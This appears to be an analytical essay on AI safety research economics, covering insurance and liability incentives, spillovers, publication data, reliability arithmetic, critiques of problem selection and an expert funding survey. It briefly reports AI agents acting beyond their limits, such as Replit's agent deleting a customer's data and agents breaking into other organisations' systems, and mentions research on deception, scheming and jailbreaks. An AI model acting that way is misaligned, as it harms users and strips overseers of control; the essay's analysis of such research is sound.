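This depends on leaders waiting. One commenter on Dai's essay doubted that they would, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's pause is evidence that leaders sometimes wait, but it comes from only one company. If leaders usually release their products anyway, Dai's objection to robustness research is much weaker, because the research then makes products safer without changing when they come out.

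Dai also discussed a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. For example, aligning current models might teach them how to align systems that people can't easily supervise. Dai answered that they should then ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

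### Which failures companies pay for

The market can solve a problem only if companies lose something by leaving it unsolved. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this happens in frontier AI. Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes and works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But most of his economic argument comes from older research on accidents and liability.

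Trout largely agrees with Critch about everyday failures. Chatbots often state false things, which annoys customers and discourages banks from using them for important work. Every company has reason to try to solve this, because success would give it a large advantage over its competitors. Trout also finds it hard to separate this kind of safety spending from spending on product quality.

He expects much less from competition when failures are rare and catastrophic. A customer can see that a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but not that its developer has halved a tiny chance of disaster. A start-up that is losing money may also worry more about falling behind a rival than about an accident that will probably never happen.

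A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected damage, so it is well worth the price to society. But a company with $10 billion in assets would go bankrupt in the disaster and leave most of the damage unpaid. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The precaution saves it only $50 million in expected losses, a quarter of the precaution's cost.

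An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. A comparable accident at one AI company would probably damage its rivals' reputations too. Each company therefore bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and shares the benefit of its caution with its rivals.

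Trout argues that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks. He cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey question also listed everyday problems, such as biased decisions, as examples of safety research, fewer experts said it should have "much more" priority. Trout infers that experts consider catastrophic risks especially neglected, but a change in wording is weak evidence for that.

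Companies have often waited for visible harm before investing. Microsoft reorganised its approach to security after the Code Red worm, and Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted a customer's data. Most of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had not secured their machine-learning systems. Google did build safeguards into its cooling system beforehand, but a failure there would have overheated Google's own servers.

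Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the best example of a company investing early to protect outsiders. But Anthropic's founders came from safety research, and its classifier team worked under a policy for preventing catastrophes, so we can't infer from them what a company without that background would have done.

### Research that competitors can copy

Even a company that wants a safety improvement may prefer somebody else to pay for the research. Suppose a new method would cost $10 million to develop and would save five companies $4 million each. The total saving would be $20 million, so the method is worth developing. But a company that developed it alone and published the results would lose $6 million, while its four competitors would each save $4 million without paying for the research. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers.

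Trout argues that spillovers probably cause companies to do too little exploratory safety research, because an algorithm is easy to copy and most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether the idea works. He does not think this applies to all safety research. Companies have, for example, refined reinforcement learning from human feedback extensively, in small steps that improve their own products.

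Of the problems in this history, drift monitoring suffers least from spillovers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can charge their cloud customers for it. The min-max formula for adversarial training is at the other extreme, because once Mądry and colleagues had published it, anyone could use it without paying them. So the market might well have produced monitoring tools by itself, but we can't assume it would have paid for basic research on robustness.

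*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Such research made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

Little of the research covered what happens once people use the models. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and other high-risk subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 67 company papers, about 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, about 6%. The companies published nine papers on medical uses, and the universities published 53. Only four papers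 in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and published papers are a poor measure of how much work companies do. Developers had deployed filters by then, so somebody must have been working on them. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to keep such work private, because detailed records of failures could help competitors or people who want to sue. A company that fixes a problem privately protects its own customers, but a hospital or a smaller developer with the same problem has to start from scratch.

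### A million operations

Critch himself gave a reason to doubt that commercially adequate reliability is enough. Suppose people use AI for some operation a million times, a modest number in a world of eight billion people, and each use has a small chance of causing a disaster such as human extinction. Even a 55% chance of avoiding disaster would require each use to be 99.99994% safe on average. At that level, the expected number of disasters is 0.6, and the chance of none is *e* to the power of −0.6, or 55%.

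The Princeton researchers suggested that an agent used in critical infrastructure might need to succeed up to 99.999% of the time. At that rate, if each failure were a disaster, we should expect ten disasters in a million operations, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000.

Most failures are much less serious than this. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million operations, usually by doing something like approving the wrong refund. It still meets Critch's figure if no more than six in every 10,000 failures are disastrous. A coding assistant in a sandbox would probably do much better than that, but it is harder to be confident about an agent that can control a power grid.

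Customers would hardly notice if engineers removed every disastrous failure from this agent, which is a problem for the market argument. The expected number of failures in a million operations would fall only from 1,000 to 999.4, so a company that judged its product by the total failure rate would see no improvement worth paying for.

Testing wouldn't easily reveal it either. To be 95% confident that an operation is 99.99994% safe, a tester would need about five million trials without a disaster, under the conditions of real use. Critch asked how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times in a changing setting after only 1,000 safe runs in a controlled one. He recognised this as a question about OOD robustness, and it was his main reason for thinking the subject worth studying.

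Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the low score for helpfulness, since answering that question is more or less what OOD research is for. One can defend Critch by separating common failures from rare ones. Companies have strong reasons to reduce common failures under distribution shift, such as a speech recogniser that can't understand an accent, but much weaker reasons to rule out a failure that happens once in a million uses. Researchers who worked on the rare failures would therefore be less likely to duplicate what companies were going to do anyway.

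### Searching where the light is

A broader criticism is that safety researchers chose the wrong problems when they turned from philosophical arguments to experiments. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares them to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that the field rewards researchers for choosing easy problems over "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". By December 2024, he had more or less given up hope that the field would mature and make much faster progress.

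Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. He thought the field's incentives favoured easier problems, and that researchers were making no progress on the deadly ones.

Yudkowsky's wider argument also challenges reliability engineering. Scientists can usually keep trying until something works. For example, most neural networks used a component called the sigmoid for decades, until researchers found a better one, the ReLU. Yudkowsky believed that people could solve alignment too if they had 100 years and unlimited attempts, but he expected the first critical attempt with superintelligence to be the only one. Engineers make systems reliable by reporting failures, finding their causes and fixing them, which is impossible if nobody survives the first failure.

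Hendrycks made a milder version of the point in a 2022 post with a co-author, saying that adversarial robustness was already well known among machine-learning researchers, while work on stopping AI systems from seeking power remained extremely neglected. He still recommended research on both.

The history gives this criticism some support. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that they could test on existing systems and that sceptical engineers would accept. Their five problems did not include deception or deliberate resistance to human control. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, but its popular form, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it, had little to do with either danger.

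That form of the problem was easy to publish on, because researchers had a public leaderboard, a clear score and plenty of conferences that would accept their papers. But it was hard to sell, so companies were not going to solve it for them. It therefore fits the criticism about problem selection better than the argument about the market. Drift monitoring, by contrast, sold well, but safety researchers had invented few of its basic methods and spent much less of their effort on it.

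It is less clear what researchers should have done instead. In 2016 nobody had a model that could plan to deceive its developers, so there was little to experiment on. Researchers could have worked on theory, as MIRI did, but they would have had fewer ways to check their conclusions. Wentworth and Yudkowsky can point to problems that received too little attention, but this doesn't show that more attention would have solved them.

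### What work on ordinary problems contributes

One reply is that methods carry over from easy problems to hard ones. People who studied adversarial images learned to distrust a defence until somebody had seriously tried to break it, and Anthropic tests its classifiers this way. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) lists adversarial training among mainstream ideas that matter for long-term safety, because researchers later used it in proposals to have AI systems debate each other.

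Another reply is that robustness research taught students to run careful experiments, a skill they could later apply to deception or control. Safety organisations in 2020 had few senior researchers who could train newcomers, whereas universities had many. One commenter on the 2020 post doubted how much this training was worth, since most academic supervisors had little to say about long-term alignment. Carlini and Olsson both moved to Anthropic after working on or funding robustness research, which suggests that at least some of the experience was useful there.

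Safety researchers may also have produced solutions earlier than the market would have. Suppose a product causes 1,000 harmful failures a year, and a new technique prevents 90% of them. If safety researchers published the technique in 2025 and companies would otherwise have developed it in 2028, the researchers prevented 2,700 failures. They can't take credit for failures prevented after 2028, because companies would have had the technique by then.

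This calculation assumes that people were already using the product in 2025. If the company had been waiting for the technique before releasing the product, as in Critch's model, there would have been no failures to prevent, and the benefit would be three more years of a useful product. Early solutions are therefore most valuable for products that companies release too soon. These probably include chatbots, because developers released them while jailbreaks were still easy.

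The 2020 post also makes the much larger claim that ordinary academic work contributes about as much to long-term safety as dedicated organisations do, or more. Its author, a PhD student, estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. By comparison, a review of dedicated safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

Under the illustrative shares used earlier, 1.9% of all AI research is relevant to long-term safety. Applied to 90,000 academics, that share is equivalent to 1,710 people. The post's 80% discount for academic work reduces this to 342, about three times the number of dedicated safety researchers.

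The result depends almost entirely on the discount. One commenter who thought it was too small guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work. If the 110 dedicated researchers did 70%, the academics did the work of another 47, so the discount should be about 97% instead of 80%.

The post is also an awkward defence of safety researchers who worked on robustness, because if thousands of academics do useful safety work without meaning to, a funder who cares about safety has less reason to pay for more of it. The author recognised this and argued that AI safety was less neglected than people in the field believed, though still highly neglected relative to its importance.

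### What specialists would fund now

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists where more money would do the most good. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited rated technical areas they knew, from a list of 105. The specialists used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage (importance).
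- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability).

The survey team ranked 76 areas by multiplying the two averages. They left out 29 others that had too few answers, including safe reinforcement learning outside language models, the area closest to safe exploration.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People who rated importance |
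|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Overseeing language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 6 |
| Measuring a model's uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
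| Theory of agents that are part of their own environment | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Underspecification, where models that do equally well in testing can behave differently in use, is the area in the table most closely related to distribution shift. It ranks far above robustness to small adversarial changes. Specialists gave their highest scores to forecasting what larger models will be able to do, testing for dangerous abilities, and overseeing agents. They would rather fund work on deception and loss of control than more work on the problems of 2016.

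The survey didn't ask about neglect directly. A low tractability score may mean an area already has plenty of money, but it may also mean the problem is very hard or needs more than $10 million. Specialists rated access control for AI systems among the most important areas, at 4.75, but gave it only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th.

The rankings are also fragile. Four people rated jailbreak defences, and if one of them had scored the area a point higher on both questions, it would have risen from 51st to joint 37th. The answers also predate the incidents in which companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems, so specialists might now worry more about prompt injection.

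The ranking gives little support to Wentworth or Yudkowsky. Practical testing and monitoring did well and theory did badly. They could object that the formula favours quick, measurable progress, but the theory of agents did no better on importance alone, where it scored slightly below jailbreak defences. In 2020, Critch considered the theory of agents the most neglected of his ten areas and gave it only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness.
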